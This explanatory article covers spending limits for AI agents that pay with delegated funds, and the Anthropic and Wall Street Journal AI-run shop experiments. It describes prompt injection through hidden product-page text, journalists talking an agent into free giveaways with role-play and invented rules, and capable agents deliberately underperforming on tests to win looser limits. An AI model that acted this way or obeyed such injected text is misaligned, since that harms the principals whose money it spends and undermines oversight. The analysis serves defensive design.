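# Spending limits for AI agents that act with other people's money

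## What a spending limit on an AI agent is

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. It opens web pages, fills in forms, runs other programs and, if allowed, pays for things. The person or organisation whose money it spends is the principal. A spending limit is a rule about how much of the principal's money the agent may pay out, to whom and how often. Delegated funds are money that still belongs to the principal but that the agent may spend within terms the principal has set. These funds don't have to be in the agent's own account. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that a company can keep its cash in one central place and give its software only the authority to spend some of it.

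### One purchase, from instruction to payment

Suppose a man asks his agent to buy wireless headphones for no more than $80. The agent compares a few shops, picks a pair at $74 and goes to the checkout. A spending limit can apply at five points between his request and the seller's bank account.

The request itself is one of them. The agent's instructions include the $80 figure, and the agent can use it to rule out more expensive options, but at this stage nothing outside the language model checks the price.

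Ordinary software around the model turns the agent's decisions into clicks and payment requests, and developers can write checks into that software. Fireblocks, a company that holds and moves cryptocurrency for businesses, offers several such checks for its payment agent, including a list of permitted merchant sites and a setting that makes the agent stop and ask for confirmation.

The wallet or card comes next. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Wallet in November in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). With it, the agent pays without seeing the card number. The man checks the item, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Each approval leaves a record of what he authorised.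 In some payment systems the principal digitally signs such a record, and the signed record, with its terms, is called a mandate.

The payments company Stripe does something similar in Link, its consumer wallet. *Giving agents the ability to pay*, published by Stripe, explains that Link gives the agent a one-time card or a token after the person approves. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Arvinte (2026) reports in *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul* that some of these cards are issued for the exact amount of the purchase. An agent with a one-time card for $74 headphones probably can't use it to buy a second pair.

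The seller can set a limit too. In October 2026 Walmart announced "Agent Profiles", which let a customer authorise a particular agent, track its orders separately and revoke its access at any time. CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* adds that Walmart bars the agents from accessing payment card data. The customer either approves every order or caps the agent's spending; Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) gives the caps as $50, $100 or $200. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its shop entirely.

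Finally, the bank that issued the card receives a request to authorise $74 and approves or declines it. A bank can also decline a payment because an agent is making it. Arvinte reports that JPMorgan Chase has blocked agents that try to pay with card details their users gave them.

### The kinds of limit

Most limits are one of five kinds, regardless of the point at which they act. A business that gives cards to its agents can set nearly all of them through its card processor. Two Stripe guides to doing this, *Issuing for agents* and *Issuing spending controls*, include typical figures.

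| Kind of limit | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-transaction cap | The most the agent may spend in one payment | Fireblocks suggests about $1 for an agent that buys single web requests |
| Period cap | The most the agent may spend in a day, week or month | Stripe applies $500 a day to a new card if the business sets no limit |
| Prefunded balance | A sum the principal sets aside for the agent, beyond which it has nothing to spend | A Fireblocks account that holds only the agent's working budget |
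| Approval threshold | The amount above which a person must agree before the payment goes out | Zero in ChatGPT Wallet, where the user approves every purchase |
| Allowlist | The sellers, categories or addresses the agent may pay | Airlines and hotels only, for a travel agent on a Stripe card |

Each type of limit covers gaps left by the others. A per-transaction cap of $1 still lets an agent spend $10,000 over ten thousand payments, so a period cap is needed to limit the total. An allowlist doesn't limit the total either, but it restricts payments to approved recipients. A prefunded balance limits spending without anyone having to add up the payments, because they stop when the account is empty. Fireblocks recommends combining a small balance with a period cap, so that if one is set wrong, the other still applies.

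### Hard and soft limits

The $80 in the man's request is a soft limit, which means it is only an instruction to the agent. A hard limit is enforced by a system that the agent cannot change, such as the card issuer's. Meow, a company that sells business accounts with such controls, says a hard limit differs from a guideline because it stops the transaction at the moment of payment.

Fireblocks' system is a clear example of a hard limit. A cryptocurrency payment needs a signature made with a secret key, which the agent never holds. The agent has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks rejects any request above the cap. The agent's own code contains no cap, only an optional balance check that is easy to mistake for one. The check stops the agent from making a payment that the account cannot cover. If the account has enough money, the agent pays whatever the merchant quotes unless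 a rule at Fireblocks forbids it.

The difference between hard and soft limits matters most under prompt injection, where someone plants text in what an agent reads to make it act against its principal's wishes. A dishonest seller could write on the product page, in text hidden from human visitors, that the buyer has raised his budget to $800. The language model receives both the buyer's $80 limit and the seller's $800 figure as text, and it may follow the wrong one. A card with an $80 cap declines the $800 charge regardless of what the agent has read.

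The same card does not help if the hidden line sends the agent to a fake shop that charges $74 and ships nothing. Only an allowlist or an attentive person would stop that purchase. Arvinte reports that payment executives say they have already seen agents buy from fake sites that never deliver.

Checks in the software around the agent are harder to classify. A confirmation step in the code can stop a payment that the model attempts after misreading a page, as long as the agent can't edit that code. It fails if an attacker takes over the machine running the agent. Fireblocks therefore treats such checks as an extra layer and enforces the caps on its own systems, so that they still apply if the customer's systems are compromised.

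Even a card limit is a hard limit only if the agent cannot change it. Stripe lets some businesses use an agent to create cardholders and cards. If the shopping agent also had that permission, it could in principle issue itself another card. Fireblocks advises customers to require two approvers for any change to the rules, which prevents the agent or a single careless employee from loosening them.

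Hard limits are not exact. Stripe's running total of a card's spending can lag by up to 30 seconds, and tips and fees that arrive later can push a card past its limit. The lag is harmless for an agent that buys one thing a day, but an agent that makes fifty payments in half a minute might get many of them through before the total updates.

### Money for goods and money for running the agent

All these limits apply to what the agent pays sellers. Running the agent also costs money, since every page it reads and every step it plans takes computing time. For consumer products, the company behind the agent often pays this cost. Meta gives Muse away and hopes that fees on purchases will offset the cost of running it, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. A business that runs its own agents pays for the computing itself.

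An agent's card spending and its computing bill can change independently. An agent that compares headphones all night and buys none charges nothing to the card but still runs up a computing bill. A cap on the card doesn't limit that bill, which needs a separate limit with the computing provider.

Some agents buy data or online services one request at a time, often for cents, through x402, a protocol for automatic payments between programs. These payments are a borderline case because they may well be for something the agent needs to do its work. But the money leaves the wallet as it would for any other purchase, so the wallet's limits apply.

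### Exposure

Exposure is the most the principal can lose before someone notices and stops the agent. It is the smallest of three amounts:

exposure = min(prefunded balance, period cap, per-transaction cap × payments per hour × hours until someone notices)

If one of the limits does not exist, its term drops out.

If an agent has a per-transaction cap of $80 and can make 60 payments an hour, it can make 480 payments in 8 hours, roughly a night, while nobody looks at the account. Without a prefunded balance or a period cap, the exposure is 480 × $80, or $38,400, even though every payment is within the cap. If the agent pays from a prefunded balance of $1,000, the exposure is $1,000. At $80 a minute, the balance is gone in 13 minutes, so the loss is the same whether the principal checks the account after two hours or eight.

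The formula is simple, but each of its terms needs some care.

The prefunded balance has to include any refill that arrives during the unwatched hours. An account that is automatically refilled with another $1,000 whenever it runs low has no fixed ceiling. Balances also add up across agents, so ten agents with $1,000 each expose the principal to a loss of $10,000.

An unwatched agent with a period cap can spend the full cap in each period that its unwatched time overlaps. Stripe's days begin at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter. With the default cap of $500 a day, an agent left alone there from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. can spend $500 before 7 p.m. and another $500 after, for a total of $1,000 in one night.

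An approval threshold lowers the per-transaction cap when nobody is available to approve payments. If payments above $20 need a person's consent and the person is asleep, the agent can make payments of at most $20, which reduces the $38,400 to $9,600. With a threshold of zero, the agent can spend nothing without approval, and the remaining risk is that the person approves a bad purchase. A single-use card also limits unattended spending, because it allows only one payment no matter how much time passes.

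Exposure is the most an agent could lose if it spent as fast as it can and none of the money came back. There is often a way to recover a card payment, through a return or a dispute with the seller. Blockchain transfers offer no such recourse, and Fireblocks warns its customers that a badly set rule or an account holding too much money can mean a permanent loss.

### How widely agents may pay in autumn 2026

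AI agents that make payments are now easy to find. Link served about 200 of them in October, including Muse and Grok, according to Stripe figures reported by Konrad (2026) in *Data*. Their daily spending through Link grew almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November, and travel made up more than 40% of it in the latest week, according to Stripe figures in Inc. Russia (2026).

The growth started from a very small base. Agents placed about $20 million of orders through Link from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to the New York Times, as cited by Landymore. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).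 CoinTurk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* cites 68.3 million agent payments on blockchains in the third quarter, worth $3.7 million in total, or about five cents each.

In two surveys, only a minority of people would let an agent pay unsupervised, but the size of that minority depends a good deal on how the question is worded. In a survey by the identity company Okta, which Digiday cites, 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase they had not reviewed, and 41% said they would never do so. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that only 6% were willing to let an agent buy on its own.

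The products also mostly rely on a person to approve purchases. Users of ChatGPT Wallet, which is open only to US subscribers of the Pro plan, approve each purchase and cannot set a spending limit. The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects users will later be able to set an amount, a category of goods or a period in advance and let the agent do the buying.

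## Why the limits are small

Approving every purchase an agent makes, even a $6 phone cable, takes time, and most of the purchases would be fine without approval. Anyone who wants to check only the more expensive ones has to choose a price above which the agent needs approval. That choice depends mainly on how often the agent gets a purchase wrong.

### When a review pays for itself

Call the price of a purchase x and the probability that it goes wrong p. When it does go wrong, the principal loses a share s of the price. A review costs c, mostly in somebody's time. If nobody reviews the purchase, the principal can expect to lose p × s × x on it. A review that catches every bad purchase saves that amount, so it pays for itself when p × s × x is greater than c. Dividing by p × s gives the approval threshold:

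approval threshold = c / (p × s)

Suppose a review takes four minutes and the reviewer's time is worth $30 an hour, so c is $2. Suppose also that returns and disputes usually recover half the price, so s is 0.5. If the agent gets one purchase in ten wrong, the threshold is 2 / (0.1 × 0.5), or $40. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, the threshold is $400.

Doubt about a new agent lowers its limit, even when the agent is as likely to be good as bad. If a principal thinks the 10% and 1% error rates are equally likely, the expected loss depends on their average, 5.5%, and the threshold is about $73. That is much closer to $40 than to $400 because skipping a bad agent's review loses more money than reviewing a good agent unnecessarily. On a $100 purchase, reviewing a good agent costs $2 and saves 50 cents on average, a net loss of $1.50, while skipping the review of a bad agent saves $2 and costs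 $5 on average, a net loss of $3.

### Changing the assumptions

The formula assumes a perfect reviewer, a fixed error rate and a partial refund. The table shows the threshold when one of these assumptions changes and the review still costs $2.

| Case | Agent wrong 10% of the time | Agent wrong 1% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic case | $40 | $400 |
| The reviewer catches only half of the bad purchases | $80 | $800 |
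| The principal recovers none of the money | $20 | $200 |
| The error rate rises by one percentage point for every $100 of price | $39 | $156 |

A careless reviewer raises the threshold because each review gives half the protection for the same $2, so fewer purchases are worth reviewing. Because this reviewer misses some bad purchases, a $2,000 purchase still carries an expected loss of $50 after review when the error rate is 10%. A per-transaction cap limits that loss, but more reviews by the same person don't.

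Reviewers also turn down good purchases. Suppose an agent has a 1% error rate, and its bad purchases cost the principal half a cent per dollar spent. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of the good purchases, and each was worth 10% more to the principal than its price, the refusals also cost about half a cent per dollar. Review then saves almost nothing per dollar spent, and the threshold rises from $400 to about $40,000.

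The threshold halves if the whole price is lost, as it is with most mistaken cryptocurrency transfers. The loss can also exceed the price. If an agent books a non-refundable flight for the wrong day, its principal has to pay for that flight and another on the right day.

Honest mistakes may not depend much on the price, but fraud does, because a thief gains more from a $500 payment than from a $5 one. The last row of the table shows a simple case of this. A thief who knows that an agent's threshold is $400 can also charge $399, and the person who would have stopped a $401 payment never sees it. A low enough threshold makes some thefts unprofitable. If a trap for one agent costs $50 to set up and works one time in five, the thief loses money on average unless he can take more than $250 each time it works. But a prompt injection on a public web page costs the same whether ten agents read it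 or ten thousand, so no practical limit would deter that thief, although a limit would still reduce what each victim loses.

A company that runs many copies of one model may need lower limits because the copies can all fail at once. Suppose 10,000 copies each make a $400 purchase, with a 1% error rate and half the price lost on each error. The expected loss is $20,000. If the copies fail independently, about 100 purchases go wrong and the company loses about that much. If they all share a flaw, such as misreading a new checkout page in the same way, there is a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 1% chance that the company loses $2 million. The formula uses only averages, so it gives a limit of $400 in both cases. A company that can afford to lose no more than $200,000 at once would have to limit each agent to $40. A second copy of the same model is also a poor reviewer, since it will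 probably misread the page too.

### Raising the limit with a clean record

The simplest way to learn an agent's error rate is to review everything it does for a while and count the mistakes. If there are none, a rule from medical statistics gives an upper bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds surgeons that an operation with no serious complications so far still carries risk. After n operations without a complication (n > 30), the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the complication rate is about 3/n.

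The rule comes from the probability that an agent with error rate p makes n purchases without a mistake, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of making 300 purchases without a mistake is about 5%. So if an agent has done this, an error rate above 1% is hard to believe. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n.

Replacing p with 3/n makes the approval threshold c × n / (3 × s). In the example with a $2 review and half the price lost, each clean purchase adds $1.33 to the threshold. Thirty clean purchases, about the fewest for which the rule works well, support a limit of $40, and 300 support $400. One bad purchase in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6% and lowers the threshold from $400 to about $253.

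Using an upper bound on the error rate isn't always cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds may backfire when used in a further decision, and recommends using whatever is already known about the risk. The approval formula calls for the error rate that the principal expects, which can be lower or higher than the bound. A principal with no prior knowledge, who considers every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, should expect one mistake in 32 purchases after 30 clean ones. That gives a threshold of $128, compared with $40 from the upper bound. Another principal may know that similar agents get about 5% of purchases wrong, and may weight that knowledge as heavily as 100 observed purchases. After 300 clean purchases, this principal should still expect an error rate of 1.25%, which gives a threshold of $320, so the $400 threshold from the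 upper bound is too high.

A clean record also depends on how hard anyone looked for mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical treatments, advises asking how thorough the methods of detection were and how long the study followed its patients. If a company notices only half of its agent's bad purchases, 300 purchases with no known errors show only that the true error rate is below about 2%, and the threshold falls to $200. An order placed yesterday doesn't count until someone has opened the parcel, because it may be empty.

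The 3/n rule only works if the next purchase resembles the earlier ones, and an attacker can make sure that it doesn't. Three hundred good purchases from honest shops are no evidence of how the agent will handle a page written to deceive it. A dishonest seller could deliver dozens of small orders, wait for the agent's limit to rise, and then take the money for a large order without delivering it. Even without an attacker, a long record of buying $10 office supplies is weak support for a $400 limit on plane tickets.

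Switching to a new model also restarts the record, because the old model made the 300 purchases. This could keep limits low for a long time. Between November 2025 and April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, added results for four OpenAI models to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, about one every seven weeks. An agent that makes ten purchases a week and gets a new model at that pace makes about 70 purchases per model, enough for a limit of $93. If the new model is similar to the old one, the principal could carry over part of the record, but would have to guess how much.

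### How economists set a cap

The approval formula assumes that the agent sometimes fails. Economists have studied a different case, in which the agent knows better than the principal what a task requires but always prefers to spend somewhat more than the principal would. An AI agent could have this bias if training left it preferring premium brands. A developer that earns a fee on purchases, as Meta hopes to with Muse, may have little reason to remove the bias.

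*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) sets out Bengt Holmström's 1984 model of this problem, which has become the standard one. The principal can't pay the agent for good choices or fine it for bad ones, and can only restrict what the agent may choose. For example, suppose the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The agent knows the right amount but spends $20 more unless a cap stops it. The principal's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount, so a $20 error is four times as bad as a $10 error.

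The best cap, k, follows in three steps.

1. The cap makes a difference only when the right amount is above k − 20, because below that the agent's choice is already under the cap.
2. Whenever the cap does make a difference, the agent spends exactly k. With squared losses, the best single amount for a range of needs is their average, so k should equal the average of the needs between k − 20 and 100.
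3. That average is (k − 20 + 100) / 2, or k/2 + 40. Setting k equal to it gives k = 80.

The $80 cap affects every purchase for which the right amount is over $60. It reduces overspending when the right amount is between $60 and $80, and forces the agent to spend too little when it is above $80. The average squared loss is 293 with the cap and 400 without it. If the principal doesn't delegate and always spends $50, the loss is 833.

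Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, showed that the best cap in this case is the top of the range minus the agent's bias. If the range ends at $100, an agent that overspends by $40 gets a cap of $60. At a bias of $50, the cap falls to $50, and the principal might as well choose the amount alone. As Anesi and Seidmann note, Melumad and Shibano also proved that more complex arrangements, such as asking the agent to report the right amount and then deciding, do no better. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that a simple range of permitted choices is still best in more general settings when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

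A principal usually doesn't know an AI agent's bias. A preliminary paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), extends the model to this case. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best cap is 1 − √(m² + v), where m is the average bias and v is its variance, which measures the principal's uncertainty. More uncertainty therefore lowers the cap even if the average bias stays the same, as it does with the approval threshold. If an agent is equally likely to overspend by $5 or by $35, its average bias is still $20, but its best cap is $75 instead of $80, and the principal's loss rises from 293 to about 378.

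Bergemann and colleagues also asked whether testing the agent beforehand would help. They assume that an agent can deliberately underperform on a test but can't exceed its ability. If more capable agents are also less biased, tests let the principal set the right limit for each agent. If more capable agents are more biased, tests are useless, because a capable agent can imitate a weaker one to get a looser limit. The principal then can't do better than giving every agent the same set of permitted choices.

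The $80 result leaves out much of what matters in real purchases:

- Squared losses make spending $20 too little exactly as bad as spending $20 too much. In practice, a buyer who is $20 short may get nothing at all.
- The bias is a fixed amount. If the agent overspends by 20% instead of by $20, the best cap is about $86. *Random Cap* (2026), which studies caps drawn at random as a way to guarantee the principal a certain result, depends on the same assumption, and its authors present their result as a benchmark rather than a universal rule.
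- The agent already knows what the principal needs. Ball and Gao (2024) found that if the agent has to make an effort to find out, the best rule may forbid a range of middle amounts as well as the highest ones, so that guessing is less attractive.
- There is only one purchase. In *Relational Delegation* (2004), Alonso and Matouschek studied a principal who deals with a series of agents over time, and found that rules with a threshold were still best when the bias was small.

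The most important things the example leaves out are mistakes by the agent and attacks on it. If there is a 1% chance that someone takes control of the agent and spends the full cap on something worthless, the best cap falls from $80 to about $76. If the chance is 10%, the best cap falls to about $59.

The maximum can be higher when the right amount can take only a few values, a case Anesi and Seidmann studied. If the right amount can only be $0, $50 or $100, the principal should allow exactly those three amounts. An agent that wants to spend $70 when $50 is right will pick $50, because $70 is closer to $50 than to $100. The agent then spends the right amount every time, and its maximum is $100 instead of $80. A one-time card for the exact price of an item has a similar effect, if whoever approves it has checked the price.

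### How reliable agents are

The limits from these calculations are only as accurate as the error rates behind them. The broadest measurements of agents' reliability come from METR, which compares agents with human experts on the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Its 80% time horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

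GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as a forum user noted in *tdko's shortform*. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when its 50% horizon was about 14 and a half hours and its 80% horizon about one hour, although METR corrected an error in its calculations the following month.

Even an 80% success rate is low for an agent that spends money. In the approval formula, a 20% error rate gives a threshold of $20. A $400 threshold requires an agent that is right 99% of the time, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

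Shopping agents may well do better than these figures suggest. Ordering a phone cable takes a person a few minutes, and when an agent fails, it often gives up before paying anything. But METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a clear test of success, and its agents did worse on messier tasks. An agent can also complete a purchase correctly but choose the wrong product.

In METR's tests, GPT-5's failures were concentrated on certain tasks. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

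An agent that fails at a task once tends to fail at it again, so copies of one model probably fail together. But an agent that has ordered the same printer paper from the same shop six times will probably manage the seventh order. A principal can reasonably allow more spending on such repeat orders than on anything new, at least until the shop changes its website.

Horizons are difficult to convert into a dollar limit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Most online purchases probably fall in that range, so an agent's failures there must depend mostly on something other than task length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that horizons could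 be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human working time were consistently wrong, but the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The newest results are mixed. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that uses longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines OpenAI's data on work inside the company.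 The length of task that AI could handle there at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

Software can check some parts of a purchase, such as whether the total is under $80 and whether the seller is on the allowlist. Deciding whether a pair of headphones suits the person who asked for them takes judgment. Progress in coding is weaker evidence that agents are getting better at such judgments than at tasks software can check.

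### Useless agents and tired reviewers

The objection that small limits make agents useless is fair when applied to a low per-transaction cap with no way around it. An agent with an $80 cap can't buy $90 headphones, however good the offer is. A low approval threshold does less harm because the agent can still make the purchase once someone agrees, but reviews take time. If an agent gets only 1% of its purchases wrong, reviewing a hundred $100 purchases costs $200 and prevents about $50 of losses. Waiting can add to the cost. If a fare rises by $3 during the delay, for example, the cost of a review rises from $2 to $5 and the threshold for this agent rises from $400 to $1,000. A principal who never revisits the limits set for a new agent can therefore end up paying for reviews that are no longer worthwhile once the agent has a good record.

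Some agents can't wait for a person to approve each payment. An agent that buys data for a few cents at a time might make thousands of payments a day, and reviewing each one at $2 would cost far more than the data. A small prefunded balance or a period cap has to limit these agents' spending instead.

The other objection is that frequent requests teach people to approve without reading. The approval formula holds the reviewer's attention constant, but attention probably falls as requests increase. Suppose an agent makes 50 purchases a day, 45 for $20 and five for $500. Each has a 2% chance of going wrong and losing half its price. Without review, the expected loss is $34 a day. If a person has to approve all 50, gets bored and catches only a fifth of the bad ones, the expected loss is still about $27. If the person reviews only the five large purchases and catches nine out of ten bad ones,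 it falls to $11.50. The catch rates are invented, but with numbers like these, raising the approval threshold from zero to $100 reduces both the losses and the reviewer's work.

Approval steps have another weakness when the agent is a machine. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, showed that requiring tedious paperwork for certain decisions can be worthwhile, even if the paperwork is pure waste. An employee who dislikes forms will avoid those decisions unless they have a good reason to make them. An AI agent can fill in a form in seconds, so the form does little to deter it, and nearly all of the burden falls on the person who has to read it.

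A principal can reduce the number of requests and still check some small purchases by reviewing one in ten at random after payment. This costs an average of 20 cents per purchase. It won't stop a bad payment, but it can reveal a rise in the error rate, for example after a change of model, while the losses are still small.

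## AI shopkeepers, from an $80 order limit to a $100,000 budget

An AI agent that runs a shop controls prices, stock and cash, and it can lose the principal's money through any of the three. Since 2025, two companies have put agents in charge of small shops with real goods and customers: Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents behave outside the laboratory. Their spending limits ranged from requiring a person to approve every purchase to setting a budget of $100,000.

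### Phase one: a fridge in the office

The first shop opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025 as part of an experiment called Project Vend. It consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. According to Anthropic, the agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, all Anthropic employees, over Slack. It could search the web and keep notes on its balance and cash flow. It ordered stock by email from Andon Labs, which posed as wholesalers and sent people to fill the fridge.

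In *Project Vend*, Willison (2025) quotes two soft limits from Claudius's instructions. The agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and it was told not to order much more than the shop could hold, about 30 of each product. The email system was a firmer limit and worked like an allowlist with one entry, because every order went to Andon Labs, whose staff could have refused an absurd one.

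The shop lost money anyway, mostly because of how Claudius sold its goods. An employee half-jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and similar orders followed. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and sold them for less than it had paid. One large batch of cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value during the trial. Employees also persuaded Claudius to issue discount codes and to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount at a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

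Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and the shop lost some income because Claudius for a time told them to send the money to an account it had made up. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink) that cost $15 online. It told the customer only that it would keep the request in mind.

Of these mistakes, only the cubes involved a purchase, and a reviewer who checked only the purchase might well have approved it. A $60 cube is a good buy if the shop sells it for $90 but not for $45, so the reviewer would also need to know the selling price, which Claudius could change at any time.

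A limit on the shop's total balance protects the principal better. Suppose the agent gets back a share r of every dollar it spends on stock, and spends all of that on more stock. A starting balance B then pays for

B × (1 + r + r² + …) = B / (1 − r)

of purchases before the money runs out. With $1,000 and goods that sell for three-quarters of their cost, the agent can buy $4,000 of stock. It could do so in fifty orders of $80, none of which would break an $80 cap. The loss still ends at $1,000, as long as nobody tops up the balance or lets it go below zero.

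### Phase two: a human buyer and an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item in stock. It could also browse suppliers' websites, but Anthropic withheld the payment interface so that Claudius always had to check with a person before buying. This is an approval threshold of zero, and it is a hard limit because an agent that can't pay can't skip the check. Another tool let Claudius create payment links and collect a customer's money before it placed an order.

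The shop did much better. Weeks with a loss became rare, and Claudius opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic mostly credits procedure. New instructions made Claudius research a product's price and delivery time before answering a request, so its quotes became higher and more realistic. Better prompts reduced the discounts, and the employees had begun to tire of haggling. Anthropic doesn't list the human check on purchases among the reasons, or say how many orders it stopped.

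The company also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, partly to end the giveaways. Cash set sales targets, required its approval for every financial decision, and prohibited sales at a margin below 50%. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. Cash also refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to be lenient with a customer.

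But Cash approved about eight times as many of these requests as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both were worse for the shop than the discounts they replaced, since a refund costs all of the revenue from a sale rather than part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash's management.

### Why a copy makes a weak supervisor

Anthropic judged that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Both agents were the same underlying model with different instructions. The shared blind spots are stronger evidence of bad supervision than the approval rate of eight in nine. Some customers may have deserved their refunds, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the approvals were mistakes.

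A supervisor helps only if it catches mistakes that the first agent misses. Suppose customers make 100 manipulative requests and Claudius falls for 20 of them. A supervisor that also falls for 20 of the 100, but whose mistakes are unrelated to Claudius's, would approve about 4 of those 20. A supervisor with the same weaknesses as Claudius might approve 18. Testing each supervisor alone on all 100 requests would not reveal this difference, because both would approve 20. In practice, the only bad requests a supervisor receives are the ones that have already fooled Claudius.

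In one such case, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash both liked the idea, and Cash began looking up wholesale prices. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract. A second opinion from the same model did not help, because neither agent connected the proposal with the law.

Both agents also tended to please people. Anthropic thinks many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A manager with the same training is also inclined to agree, including with the agent it manages. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had been chatting all night, with messages about "eternal transcendence".

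The fall in discounts suggests that an AI manager can still enforce a narrow rule. Whether the manager reduced leniency overall is much less certain, because refunds and credits rose during the same phase and Anthropic also changed the models, tools and prompts. A manager built on a different model would probably share fewer of Claudius's mistakes. Ordinary software would prevent the simplest errors better than either kind of AI manager. A checkout that rejects any price below cost would have blocked the cheap cube sales, however persuasive the customer was.

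### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

The Wall Street Journal's newsroom took over the experiment in mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) covers three weeks of trading. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge bolted to its side and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so the business relied on customers' honesty. Stern filled the shelves herself.

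Claudius started with $1,000. In the first version of the trial, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a week, Stern had to approve each purchase. In the second version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash as manager, Claudius could place individual orders of up to $80 on its own.

The agent was strict at first and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, took more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Another, Rob Barry, cited an invented company rule and told Claudius to stop charging for goods, and it dropped all prices to zero. Around the same time, Claudius bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and some wine, and gave them all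 away.

Stern places the PlayStation purchase in the first version of the trial, before the $80 limit existed, when a person had to approve every order. She writes that Claudius approved the PlayStation but doesn't mention whether she did. Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, mentions the limit before the purchase and doesn't separate the two versions, which can make the purchase look like a failure of the limit.

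If she approved the purchase, the approval step worked as designed, but she was also a reporter who wanted to see what the agent would do. If she didn't, the order somehow got past her. A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, so an $80 limit enforced outside the model would have blocked the purchase either way. Stern doesn't explain what enforced the limit.

The size of the loss is also unclear. The headline of Stern's article puts it at hundreds of dollars, but she writes that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red after the first version's giveaways, and Wilkins reports a final debt of about $1,000. The refund for the PlayStation, which the newsroom returned, may explain some of the gap. If the higher figure is right, Claudius lost more than the $1,000 it started with, and that money wasn't a true prefunded balance, because spending continued after it was gone.

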